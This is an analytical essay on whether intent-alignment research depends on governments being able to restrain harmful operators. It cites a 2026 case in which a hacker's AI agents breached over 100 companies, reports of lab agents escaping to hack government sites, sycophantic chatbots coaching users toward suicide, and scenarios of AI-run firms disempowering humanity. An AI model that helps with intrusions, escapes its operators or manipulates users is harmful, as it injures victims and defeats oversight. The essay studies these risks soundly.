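# Whether narrow technical alignment research assumes governance capacity that does not exist

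## Obedient AI systems and the problems they leave to governments

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the technical work addresses a narrow version of this problem, which is how to build a system that tries to do what its operator wants, where the operator is the person or organisation instructing it. Researchers working on that version generally leave it to public institutions to stop operators who want to do harm and to decide who may direct very powerful systems. AI researchers disagree about whether legislatures, regulators and international bodies can do either job, and about how much it matters for alignment research if they cannot.

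### A hacker with obedient agents

A 2026 hacking campaign is a clear example of the problem of harmful operators. On 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) to hack e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), the agents had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

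The hacker did very little, giving the AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites, and a typical successful break-in took them around 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher who observed the attacks, estimated that they cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in. The agents appeared to run on a mixture of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Claude Code, the coding agent of the American company Anthropic. The extent of the damage is unclear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information.

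As far as anyone can tell, the hacker's agents did not malfunction. They tried to break into systems, as the hacker wanted. The same NDTV text mentions a different kind of incident, in which agents that AI companies had accidentally let loose hacked their way out of laboratories and into government websites. Engineers can hope to prevent those incidents by making agents follow their operators more faithfully, but the same change would make the hacker's agents more useful to the hacker.

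Other criminals are doing the same thing. In November 2026 Google's threat-intelligence group described Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent, in what the group considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack, as Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported. ("First" is hard to square with the October campaign, where Fagerland also saw intrusions run from start to finish without a human. Perhaps Google and Fagerland count different things as full automation.)

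### What narrow alignment means

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined the narrow problem in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, in wording that later authors still cite. He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment.

Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to be helpful. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or not know that an action has a bad side effect. An assistant who wrongly thinks someone prefers apples to oranges, and so buys apples, is still aligned because the assistant was trying to do what that person wanted. Alignment in this sense concerns motive, so more knowledge or skill makes an assistant better but not more aligned.

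Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and one cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people are motivated by it. Christiano thought "what H wants" was even harder to define.

For the dispute over governance, though, the vagueness matters less than the fact that he deliberately put no limit on what H may want, so even a hacker can be H. He separated the problem of getting the system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. He granted that a broader definition would be defensible, but he preferred the narrow one because the extra problems seemed to him much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

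His example of misalignment in the AXRP interview makes the omission hard to notice. He imagines an AI system trying to fill the future with paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. The operator and everyone else are on the same side in that example, unlike the hacker and Deere, so a system that serves the operator serves everyone.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a narrowly aligned system as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want, but designers and users can want different things. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, so that on those requests it follows the developer over the customer. If the customer gets around the training, the model becomes aligned with the customer and misaligned with the developer. Narrow alignment techniques can therefore help prevent misuse, provided the developer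 wants to use them that way and keeps control of the model. The techniques cannot ensure that every developer meets both conditions.

### One operator or many

Christiano's definition has one A and one H. Two years later Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked what happens when there are more of either. They treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a system, and they sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, with the humans always first. A "single" stakeholder may be a company or another institution, as long as it is organised well enough to count as one person from the system's side. (When that condition holds, they say, is an open research question.)

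The examples and the right-hand column below are an application of their scheme to Christiano's definition.

| Delegation | Example | What narrow alignment settles |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A firm uses one coding assistant | Whether the assistant tries to do what the firm wants |
| Single/multi | A hacker runs a group of agents | Whether each agent tries to do what the hacker wants, but not how the agents affect one another |
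| Multi/single | Several ministries share one planning system | Very little until the ministries agree on what they want |
| Multi/multi | Rival trading firms run their own algorithms | Whether each algorithm serves its own firm, but not what they jointly do to the market |

Narrow alignment fully covers single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system, and partly covers cases with more people or systems. In their 2020 survey, Critch and Krueger found that most of the technical research people cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk was about single/single delegation. They considered this understandable, because getting a system to do what even one person wants is hard. Multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many systems, has already gone wrong in the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' use of trading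 algorithms.

Critch and Krueger also doubt that the single/single case will last. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. Critch gave an example in Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview from the same year. Suppose Microsoft pays OpenAI to summarise its customers' emails, and Microsoft's developers use the summaries to decide what to fix next. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summaries and Microsoft for the product, but nobody is responsible for the whole.

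The scheme counts only the people who delegate, so it leaves out the hacker's victims, who delegated nothing, and Deere has no place in the table. Serious harm to outsiders can therefore happen in the single/single case, which alignment research handles best. Disputes over who should be in charge arise as soon as there are several claimants. A society could solve either problem without solving the other.

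### Misuse and legitimacy

Misuse is harm that an operator or user deliberately causes with a system that does as it is told. The definition excludes accidents and agents that escape their operators' control, and it does not depend on what toolmakers intended. The hacker had used Cairn, an open-source platform for AI problem-solving, and Cairn's author protested in a post that harmful hacking was "not my intention", according to NDTV. That may well be true, but the break-ins are still misuse.

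Misuse can be hard for an AI system to recognise. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes criminals using several open-source tools that developers wrote for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and report the weak points. The commands in a paid test and a criminal attack can be identical. The difference is the owner's permission, which is given outside the system and which an operator can lie about.

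Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that large-scale misuse seems to require a fair degree of alignment, because an operator cannot carry out a plan with a system that does not reliably act on the operator's goals. They think that some approaches to alignment need not, in principle, raise the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do. They are writing about hypothetical AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work, but the October campaign suggests that less capable systems can be useful to a criminal without being very dependable. The hacker broke into roughly one site in twelve and, at $50 per success, could afford the failures.

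Developers do some of the work of preventing misuse themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks, each with its own strategy. To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model is capable of causing harm and, if it is, adds security measures and restricts deployment. The paper classes most harms from failures in multi/multi settings as "structural risks". The company's strategy does not focus on this much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own remedy. A company's framework also binds only that company, so dealing with competitors that have laxer rules, or none, usually falls to governments.

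Legitimacy is the question of whether those who direct powerful AI systems have a right to do so that the people affected could accept. It can arise even without misuse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines a company, Alpha Corp, that announces it will build a superintelligent machine and use it to make the world good. Even if Alpha Corp means no harm and its machine does exactly what it asks, many people would still question its right to do this. Critch expects dissent among the company's own staff and pressure from outside. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and doubt that any human being could be trusted with the power that controlling such a system would bring.

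They also separate the technical question of how to align a system with given values from the ethical question of which values to choose. Legitimacy raises the further question of who chooses them. An answer everyone agrees is wise might still come from someone with no standing to impose it. "Could accept" is also a loose standard, so people will argue about when an operator has met it. Legality alone does not settle the question, because people may not accept the laws they live under.

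### What governance capacity consists of

Governance capacity is the ability of public institutions to make rules for AI, detect breaches and stop them in time. Legislatures pass statutes, and regulators write the detailed rules, inspect and impose penalties. Courts interpret the rules in particular disputes and can order punishment or compensation, usually relying on the work of police and prosecutors. International organisations try to hold states to common rules, which matters because the October campaign involved a Chinese model, an American model and victims on three continents.

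The four countries in that campaign already had the most basic rule they needed, since breaking into other people's computers was a crime in all of them. Whether the law should also put duties on the companies whose models the hacker used is a harder question. Fagerland, who works for a private company, NorForge, discovered the breach largely by luck. He found the hacker because some users of Cairn had inadvertently left their installations open to anyone scanning the web.

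Public bodies also detect such misuse. According to ETV Bharat, the FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, another open-source attack platform, which criminals had been using since at least August. The public warning came at least ten weeks after the first known criminal use, though the FBI may have known about it earlier. A warning helps firms defend themselves, but it does not stop attackers, because ARTEX is open source and people who already have a copy can keep using it.

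Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. A parliament can pass an excellent statute that no agency has the staff to enforce, and an agency can watch an attack unfold but have no power over the person running it. Deciding which operators are legitimate is a separate ability, because inspectors cannot detect an illegitimate operator until an accepted procedure has settled who the legitimate ones are.

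### The question and two answers

The criticism that narrow alignment research assumes governance capacity that does not exist holds only if the value of the research depends on institutions doing their part and those institutions cannot do it, at least in the time available. In 2020, Critch and Krueger described an optimistic and a pessimistic view of this. On the optimistic view, people and institutions with powerful single/single systems will find non-technical ways to coordinate their use. On the pessimistic view, they will struggle to do so unless researchers have worked out technical solutions for the multi/multi case in advance. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which view would prove right and recommended preparing anyway.

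Critics of narrow alignment, including Critch and the AI researcher Stephen Casper, answer that the research does depend on institutions that are missing or too weak. A technique that makes AI systems obedient makes them more useful to whoever holds them, even criminals and would-be autocrats, and the benefit to everyone else depends on someone restraining those people. The critics argue that if nobody can, researchers should not assume that solving alignment makes the world safer, and some should work on other problems.

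Defenders of narrow alignment research, including Christiano, argue that alignment is worth solving regardless of the state of institutions, because a powerful system that nobody can direct is dangerous whoever deploys it, and because the work cannot wait for legislatures. They expect institutions to adapt as the technology spreads. Some add that engineers lack the training and the mandate to decide how a society should govern AI.

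## The argument that alignment research relies on missing institutions

The critics of narrow alignment research disagree about how dangerous AI is and about what researchers should do instead. Their claims still fit together into one argument, although none of them states it in quite this form:

1. Narrow alignment makes an AI system try to do what its operator wants. It does not change what the operator wants.
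2. Obedient systems can still cause catastrophes, because some operators are malicious or reckless and because many obedient systems together can do harm that no operator intended.
3. Preventing those catastrophes takes public institutions that can restrain operators and manage the combined effects of their systems.
4. Today's institutions cannot do this, and they are not improving fast enough.
5. Progress in alignment leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, which gives institutions less time.
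6. Therefore more alignment research does little by itself to make the world safer, and may make it more dangerous. People who want to reduce the risk should work on institutions first.

Premise 1 follows from Christiano's definition. Together with premise 2, it implies that alignment alone is not enough for safety. This would be true even if regulators were excellent, because safety would still depend on their regulating. Evidence about real governments matters only from premise 4 onwards. The claim that alignment research does not help also needs premises 4 and 5, though it is easily confused with the claim that alignment is not sufficient.

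### Obedient systems in careless or hostile hands

Stephen Casper, who works on both technical safeguards and AI governance, argued in 2025 that alignment could be sufficient for safety only if systemic effects could not cause a catastrophe and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts that either condition holds. He thinks that once AI is powerful enough to transform society, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He considers a monopoly unlikely, since no country managed to use nuclear weapons to gain control of the world in the 1940s. If AI spreads, he argues, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

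Casper also uses nuclear technology to show what a solved alignment problem might look like. Reactors produce power and warheads destroy cities when their owners want them to. He is glad that power-plant disasters are rare, but nuclear war remains a danger for political reasons. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he added that getting through the 1960s did not make the world safe from nuclear weapons, because people will always have to manage them.

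The nuclear comparison shows that people can control a technology very well and still be in danger from it. Control still matters, since warheads that went off by themselves would be much worse than the ones that exist. The comparison is also slightly awkward for a critic of weak institutions, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Physical scarcity may explain some of that. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) suggests that amateurs who worked out bomb designs have not built the bombs because they cannot get the fissile material. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and the hacker in the October campaign needed about $5,000.

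Casper's best evidence comes from image generators. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data, checked users' requests, and banned accounts that broke the rules. Casper, who studies sexual deepfakes, told Shapira that he has never found a sign of any online community consistently using DALL-E 2 to make them. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out four months later. Its training data included a lot of pornography, and people have been making non-consensual deepfakes with open models ever since. OpenAI was careful, and its rules took priority over users' requests, but Casper thinks this did very little to make image generation as a whole safe.

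He also cites three incidents from 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT-4o flattered users so much that it sometimes coached them towards suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let users undress people in photographs. He says researchers understood the causes of all three by the end of 2023. He guesses that for every catastrophe that happens to a well-meaning developer who follows best practice, 10 or 100 will come from people who ignore best practice or want to do harm.

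The incidents support only part of that guess. The companies presumably did not want the flattery or the praise for Hitler, so these were alignment failures, though existing methods could have prevented them. Only the undressing feature did what its users asked. Three episodes with today's chatbots are also weak evidence about the ratio for much more capable systems.

### Harm that no operator intends

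Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that obedient systems could produce a harmful society even if every operator were decent and careful, because alignment "does not compose". A group of agents may do something no one wants although each agent does what its own operator wants. A group that serves all its members may still damage the people and institutions around it.

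His clearest example is ordinary paperwork. Many public bodies can cope with comments, applications and legal filings only because each one takes somebody time to write. AI makes it easy to submit hundreds. An office can be overwhelmed even if every AI system involved is faithfully helping someone with a legitimate request. This example is especially relevant to the critics' argument because the failure occurs in an institution. If AI systems weaken public bodies in this way, governance capacity could shrink just as the need for it grows.

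Großmann's other examples fit less neatly. One, from a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, is software that tells police where to patrol. Officers record more crime in the places they visit, so the software, which learns from their records, sends still more officers there. A police department presumably does not want that, and a system that understood the loop and was trying to serve the department would avoid it. On Christiano's definition, then, the system lacks knowledge, not alignment. The department could fix the harm by buying better software.

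In another example, a small hacking group runs into unfamiliar software and is about to give up. An AI system then explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each piece of help is permissible, but together they make the attack possible. This illustrates well how small improvements can have large effects, though it is a case of misuse and belongs with Casper's worry about operators.

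Großmann also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that a population of agents that tend to conform can drift towards the opposite of the position each would take alone. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with multi-agent organisations, using models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. On the narrow definition, the organisations may have been better aligned than the single agents, since they gave the business more of what it wanted, but they did so less ethically, which is close to what the critics fear.

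Six years earlier, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, had described the problem across the whole economy. As in the multiplicity thesis, he expected that companies able to make powerful systems obey individual users would sell them widely, partly because hoarding them would look antisocial and annoy politicians. He called the result an "alignment revolution". Many people and firms would have capable systems working for them, and society would become so complicated that people could no longer follow important developments or hold the economy accountable for keeping them alive and well.

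The same post considers a case in which people hand tasks to AI systems, or AI systems deal with one another, a million times, and any one of these events could lead to disaster. To be just 55% confident that all of them are safe, one needs to be about 99.99994% confident in each, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is roughly 0.55. The calculation treats the events as independent. If all the systems share the same possible flaw, they will tend to be safe or unsafe together, so the required confidence in each is lower, but a single mistake would then affect every system.

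### How weak the institutions have to be

Critch did not believe current legal norms were developed enough to "stably manage a global economy" full of individually aligned systems. People could in principle agree to slow down an alignment revolution until the law caught up. Critch expected events to move too fast for human monitors, so society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He also thought most legal systems handle harm better when one party is responsible than when several parties cause it by interacting. The flash crash is an example of the second kind of harm, since many trading programs contributed to it.

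Critch also pointed to a gap in the law. Drug companies need authorisation to make synthetic viruses and must follow standard safety protocols and admit outside auditors, but in 2020 a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private. He still considered existing legal norms much better than the replacements that many computer scientists propose. He also thought it a terrible idea to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people could not check the answers.

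These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they are predictions, not a record of how institutions have performed. The description of the law is also six years old, so anyone relying on premise 4 needs to check it against what governments have done since.

Nielsen makes the premise more precise. He accepts that for each lasting failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. But he worries that fixing problems as they arise works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt. An agency that takes five years to write a rule can handle a danger that takes ten years to develop, but not one that develops in a year. The critics therefore need to show only that governments are slow compared with this technology, which is a narrower claim than that governments are incompetent in general,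 and easier to test.

Premise 3 also assumes that stronger institutions would use their strength well. In a comment on Critch's post, Daniel Filan objected that regulators often become lenient towards the established companies they oversee and strict towards newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands for accountability. A captured regulator could have plenty of staff and legal powers and still fail to stop a dangerous operator if that operator had captured it.

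### Whether alignment research speeds up deployment

Critch scored ten research fields for how much they help with "existential safety", which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He gave preference learning, in which a system learns what people want from their choices and feedback, 1 out of 10. He considered it and alignment research in general unhelpful because he thought they bring forward the day when companies deploy powerful systems, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He called the scores entirely subjective, and still thought researchers could learn something useful from the work.

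He considered two ways in which alignment might help all the same. It could be a metaphor for keeping AI technology as a whole compatible with human survival, but he thought the metaphor left out the interactions between many people and systems that worried him most. Or someone could use aligned systems to govern dangerous AI directly, which he thought came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. (Christiano replied that developers with better control over their systems would simply be less likely to build ones that do things nobody wants.)

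The claim about speed depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company will release an agent as soon as it does what users want 99 times out of 100, and better techniques let it reach that mark six months early. The agent is no more reliable than it would have been, and legislators lose six months. Critch defended this view in an exchange with Christiano about research on making systems robust to new situations, arguing that reliability dominates release decisions so strongly that one can treat it as the only factor. If companies trade reliability off against other qualities, as Christiano thought more plausible, some of the research would make products safer. Casper's incidents favour Christiano's view. Companies released ChatGPT-4o and Grok with faults that they knew how to avoid, which is hard to explain if reliability is the only factor.

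By 2024 Critch was applying the point to all technical safety research. An obedient system can help a user build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), for instance by writing code, and a truthful system can help by answering the user's questions. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, helps developers understand their systems and so build the next ones faster. Critch concluded that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately use them to ship products and improve their own programming tools. He argued that no technical advance is safe in itself and that researchers need a "social model", an explicit account of who will use their results and for what.

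Interpretability is a surprising item on that list, because Critch had given it 8 out of 10 in 2020. He scored it highly partly because it might help rival institutions and countries trust one another enough to sign treaties, though he warned that he might lose enthusiasm if the work became mainly commercial or military. He had also become less sure that speed is bad. A later start might let developers use a large stock of computing power all at once, and he was happy that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it showed the public what was coming. If faster deployment sometimes makes people safer, premise 5 supports the conclusion only if there is an argument that this particular speed-up is harmful.

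Casper told Shapira that the worst effect of alignment research is the Jevons paradox. Steam engines that burned less coal per mile were cheaper to run, so people used them more and burned more coal in total. Similarly, companies that can make each powerful system less risky may deploy so many more of them that the total risk rises. Casper finds this very plausible but offers no estimate.

Total risk can rise even when alignment research makes each system safer, if enough more systems are deployed. Let *a* be the risk that a deployed system does something harmful its operator does not want, and *m* the risk of harm from misuse or from the combined effects of obedient systems. With *n* systems, the total risk is *n*(*a* + *m*). Suppose alignment research cuts *a* by 90% and leaves *m* unchanged. The total then rises if the number of systems grows by more than a factor of (*a* + *m*)/(0.1*a*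 + *m*).

| Share of the original risk due to misalignment | Growth in the number of systems that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times as many |
| 50% | 1.8 times as many |
| 10% | 1.1 times as many |

If misalignment is most of the danger, deployment has to grow more than fivefold before the research does net harm. If most of the danger lies elsewhere, as Casper believes, growth of about 10% is enough. Someone who fears rogue AI above all can therefore accept the paradox and still want the research. Institutions affect the result through *m*, which is smaller when governments can stop harmful operators. The calculation leaves out the possibility that alignment raises *m* by making systems more useful to criminals, which would support the critics. It also ignores companies that would deploy badly aligned systems anyway, which would weaken the critics' case.

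### Moving effort to institutions

Even if every premise holds, whether researchers should change priorities depends on what would happen to alignment without them. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Critch's post, distinguished "atomic" alignment, which aligns one AI system with one user, from "social" alignment, which aligns all AI systems with society as a whole. Which deserves more work depends on how fast each would progress by default, how hard each is, whether one has to come first, and how bad life would be for everyone else if a small group with obedient AI took power. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus.

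Casper thinks alignment is, more likely than not, already good enough. Some researchers have moved in his direction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved, and this year's cases of agents hacking their way out of AI companies' laboratories support that. Casper's optimism also depends on his belief that the world will get second chances after mistakes, which Shapira does not share.

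Casper gives two reasons why so many people still concentrate on alignment. The first is that the AI safety community consists largely of technical people trained to solve well-defined problems. The second is that the focus suits AI companies. A company that presents the danger as a technical fault can build what it already wanted to build and call the work safety, and success would bring it enormous wealth and enough power to rival the democratic institutions that are supposed to restrain it. This is a fair reason to be suspicious when companies set the research agenda, but it isn't evidence that the technical problem is small, because companies can profit from true claims too.

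Casper wants the AI safety community to shift its priority from alignment to government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparation. He told Shapira that he would like higher taxes on AI companies and more legal liability for harm. He would probably press a button that stopped research on aligning systems smarter than humans with their creators' goals. He does not reject all technical work, and his own research includes removing dangerous abilities from models and making openly published models harder to tamper with.

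Advising researchers to leave alignment for policy makes sense only if institutions are weak now and would improve noticeably with more people working on them. If institutions can't be improved in the time available, a researcher who makes the move achieves nothing, and if they would adapt anyway, the move is unnecessary. Casper sets an easier goal by comparing AI with crime, which no society expects to abolish. Institutions would only have to make incidents rarer and easier to survive. That standard is reasonable for deepfakes and break-ins, but it is much less reassuring for the extinction risks that concern Critch, because a single incident could kill everyone.

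## The reply that alignment is urgent and institutions will adapt

Most defenders of narrow alignment research accept that an obedient system doesn't improve its operator and can do great harm. They object, for several independent reasons, to the conclusion that people should work on institutions first.

### Aligned AI in ordinary institutions

Christiano made the most optimistic reply in a comment on Critch's 2020 post. He saw two default routes from single/single alignment to a world of many people and many systems. First, a technique that makes AI follow one person can also make it follow an organisation, so people can keep forming firms and governments as they do now, and those bodies will use AI. Second, systems that represent individuals can deal with one another in markets and democracies. A tax authority, for instance, could use an aligned system to check accounts that companies had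 prepared with theirs.

Christiano had a similar answer to Critch's fear that society would become too complicated to follow. He argued that AI systems could represent people's interests in understanding and changing society, and that making them do this well is again a single/single problem. He didn't think institutions would adapt on their own. He thought improving them directly, in anticipation of AI, was one of the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

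Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not automatically make society healthier, and may hasten its destruction. Großmann's overloaded public offices are a small example, since every applicant gets better help but the office stops working. Critch wanted systems that serve their users and also fit into society, meaning that they are beneficial and fair and that outsiders can see how they work. Without those features, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. The largest share of his estimate of existential risk came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

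Critch (2021) tried to make this concrete with a story about a "production web" in a follow-up post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies sell software that manages staff and recommends business decisions, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in digital currencies that leave auditors no paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people realise the firms are working against them, they are too dependent on the firms to stop them. The firms eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

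In another version, regulators do demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. Critch compares the process to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Aligning or shutting down a single company would likewise leave the competitive pressure in place.

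Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that a firm with aligned AI could also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently, and he asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He thought intent alignment was enough to prevent this particular disaster. The story supports this view, because the companies' real objectives are opaque parameters left over from training, so the firms are misaligned with their owners as well as with everyone else. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, concluded that fixing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make the story implausible, and Critch agreed.

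Christiano also noticed a tension with Critch's earlier argument about speed. If reliability alone decides when companies release a system, it is odd that the firms in the story adopt less well-aligned technology because it is more capable. Critch answered that companies do wait for a system to be reliable, but only reliable enough to protect their competitive position, and human survival may require much more reliability. In that case, better alignment techniques would be useful mainly if someone made companies meet a higher standard.

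Shareholders are also only some of the people affected. Kosoy pointed out in the 2020 discussion that the outcome depends on how much power extra money buys. If one enormous investment produces a system far ahead of the rest, whoever controls it has all the power. If cheap personal systems are collectively as strong as those of companies and governments, ordinary people keep their influence, and the remaining problem is whether the systems cooperate. In the intermediate case, many organisations have powerful AI but most people do not. Kosoy expected a free market to make everyone else irrelevant in that case, and thought regulation was arguably the only remedy, comparable to the state's monopoly on violence. Christiano asked why technical research would help with this, since a group that had seized power would have no reason to use techniques for sharing it. This is a good objection to Critch's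 research programme, but governments would still have to deal with the danger.

### Whether governments will still need people

Christiano's default routes assume that firms and governments will keep representing the people they are supposed to represent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could change without any hostile AI or sudden technical breakthrough. It claims that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that relies on its citizens' work for taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes from AI profits, it loses much of that reason, and AI may also give it unprecedented influence over culture, which makes resistance harder. Institutions could then become less responsive to citizens while still doing what their leaders want.

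The usual comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. Many of them are poorly accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive some income that doesn't come from labour. Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people at all.

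*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, accepts that states could neglect their citizens and that power could pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. It questions whether all humans would lose power, because people who lead a government or a top AI company could presumably keep directing their systems if those systems were aligned. This is a strong objection to the forecast that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, but it offers little reassurance to the billions of people outside that small group. The response and the paper are fairly close on what governance has to do.

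*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) judges this family of forecasts rather unlikely because it leaves the social mechanisms too vague. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Christiano's side. He described his two default routes in a few sentences and did not explain why governments would stay representative.

According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on human-owned companies through which AI agents could act, humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will keep these powers in law, but the dispute is over whether votes will still influence a government that no longer needs the voters.

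*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal condition for when such protections last. An AI that wants resources people have would respect the institutions protecting them only while its losses from doing without humans and from a conflict add up to more than the share of resources people need to be no worse off than before AI. If people need 5% of total output, and the AI would lose 4% by doing without human work and another 3% in a conflict, the arrangement holds. If automation cuts the loss from doing without human work to 1%, the total falls to 4% and the arrangement fails. Economic growth can help by shrinking the share people need, but only up to a point.

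The condition describes an AI with competing wants of its own, so it does not apply directly to an obedient system. Replacing the AI with a government or a rich owner that has obedient machines gives a similar result, except that owners are human and may care about other humans. The paper also allows that laws would protect people if they still held after people had lost their leverage. But someone has to enforce those laws, so that protection depends on whether the enforcer is aligned with the public.

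This reasoning weakens the optimistic reply, but it also raises a problem for the critics. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions, based on research that nobody has yet done. They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. If institutions weaken as AI spreads, there is also limited time to follow the critics' advice to strengthen them.

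### Systems that nobody can direct

Another reply, which doesn't depend on optimism about governments, is that even the best regulator can't direct a powerful system if nobody knows how to make it do what people want.

In the comments on Casper's 2025 post, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, technical alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that without a solution to the technical problem, the world ends up with a recipe for summoning ever more powerful demons that don't care whether humans live or die. He added that more and more people would get the recipe, and that using it would be very profitable, much as slave labour is profitable until the slaves revolt.

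Byrnes thinks there are two ways to avoid extinction from AI far more capable than humans. One is for people never to build it. The other is to work out practices that make it safe and to ensure that everyone who builds it follows them. He considers all three tasks very hard. On this view, the second approach fails if developers are careful but lack a working method, or if they have one and ignore it. The critics are right that a method isn't enough, but that is no reason to stop looking for one.

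Byrnes illustrates the point with biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest containment for dangerous pathogens. He says that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2, which he considers inadequate, but nobody would conclude from this that inventing BSL-4 was a waste of time. He wants some people to make strict containment cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to use it, others to argue against doing the riskiest research at all, and others to try to stop bioterrorists.

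Casper agreed that it is good to have BSL-4 laboratories, just as it is good that nuclear weapons do not go off by accident, and said he was not arguing that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He objected that AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. He repeated that progress on alignment hastens powerful AI and makes misuse more acute. The BSL-4 analogy is weakest on this last point, because a technique that makes an agent follow instructions also makes it a better product and a better weapon, whereas a sealed laboratory does not make a virus more useful to a terrorist. A closer comparison might be a containment method that also made viruses easier to grow.

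Alignment can also help regulators directly. Critch's programme concerns governance demands, his term for social or political pressure for AI to have some property, such as fairness or safety. He wanted researchers to anticipate these demands and show that engineers can meet them, because a demand that engineers can meet is easier to turn into law. Shah pointed out that most of these demands will be vague. To comply, a developer has to work out which behaviour satisfies the demand, train the system to behave that way, and check that it still does so in unfamiliar situations. Much alignment research consists of these tasks. In 2020 Shah expected this method to work within a decade for a rule that chatbots should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

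A commenter named Nisan similarly argued that better techniques would legitimise a demand that companies not make products that do things literally nobody wants, because companies could no longer claim it was impossible. Nisan added that some tools for agreement among many people may first need reliable single/single alignment. Nisan's example is an agent that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third.

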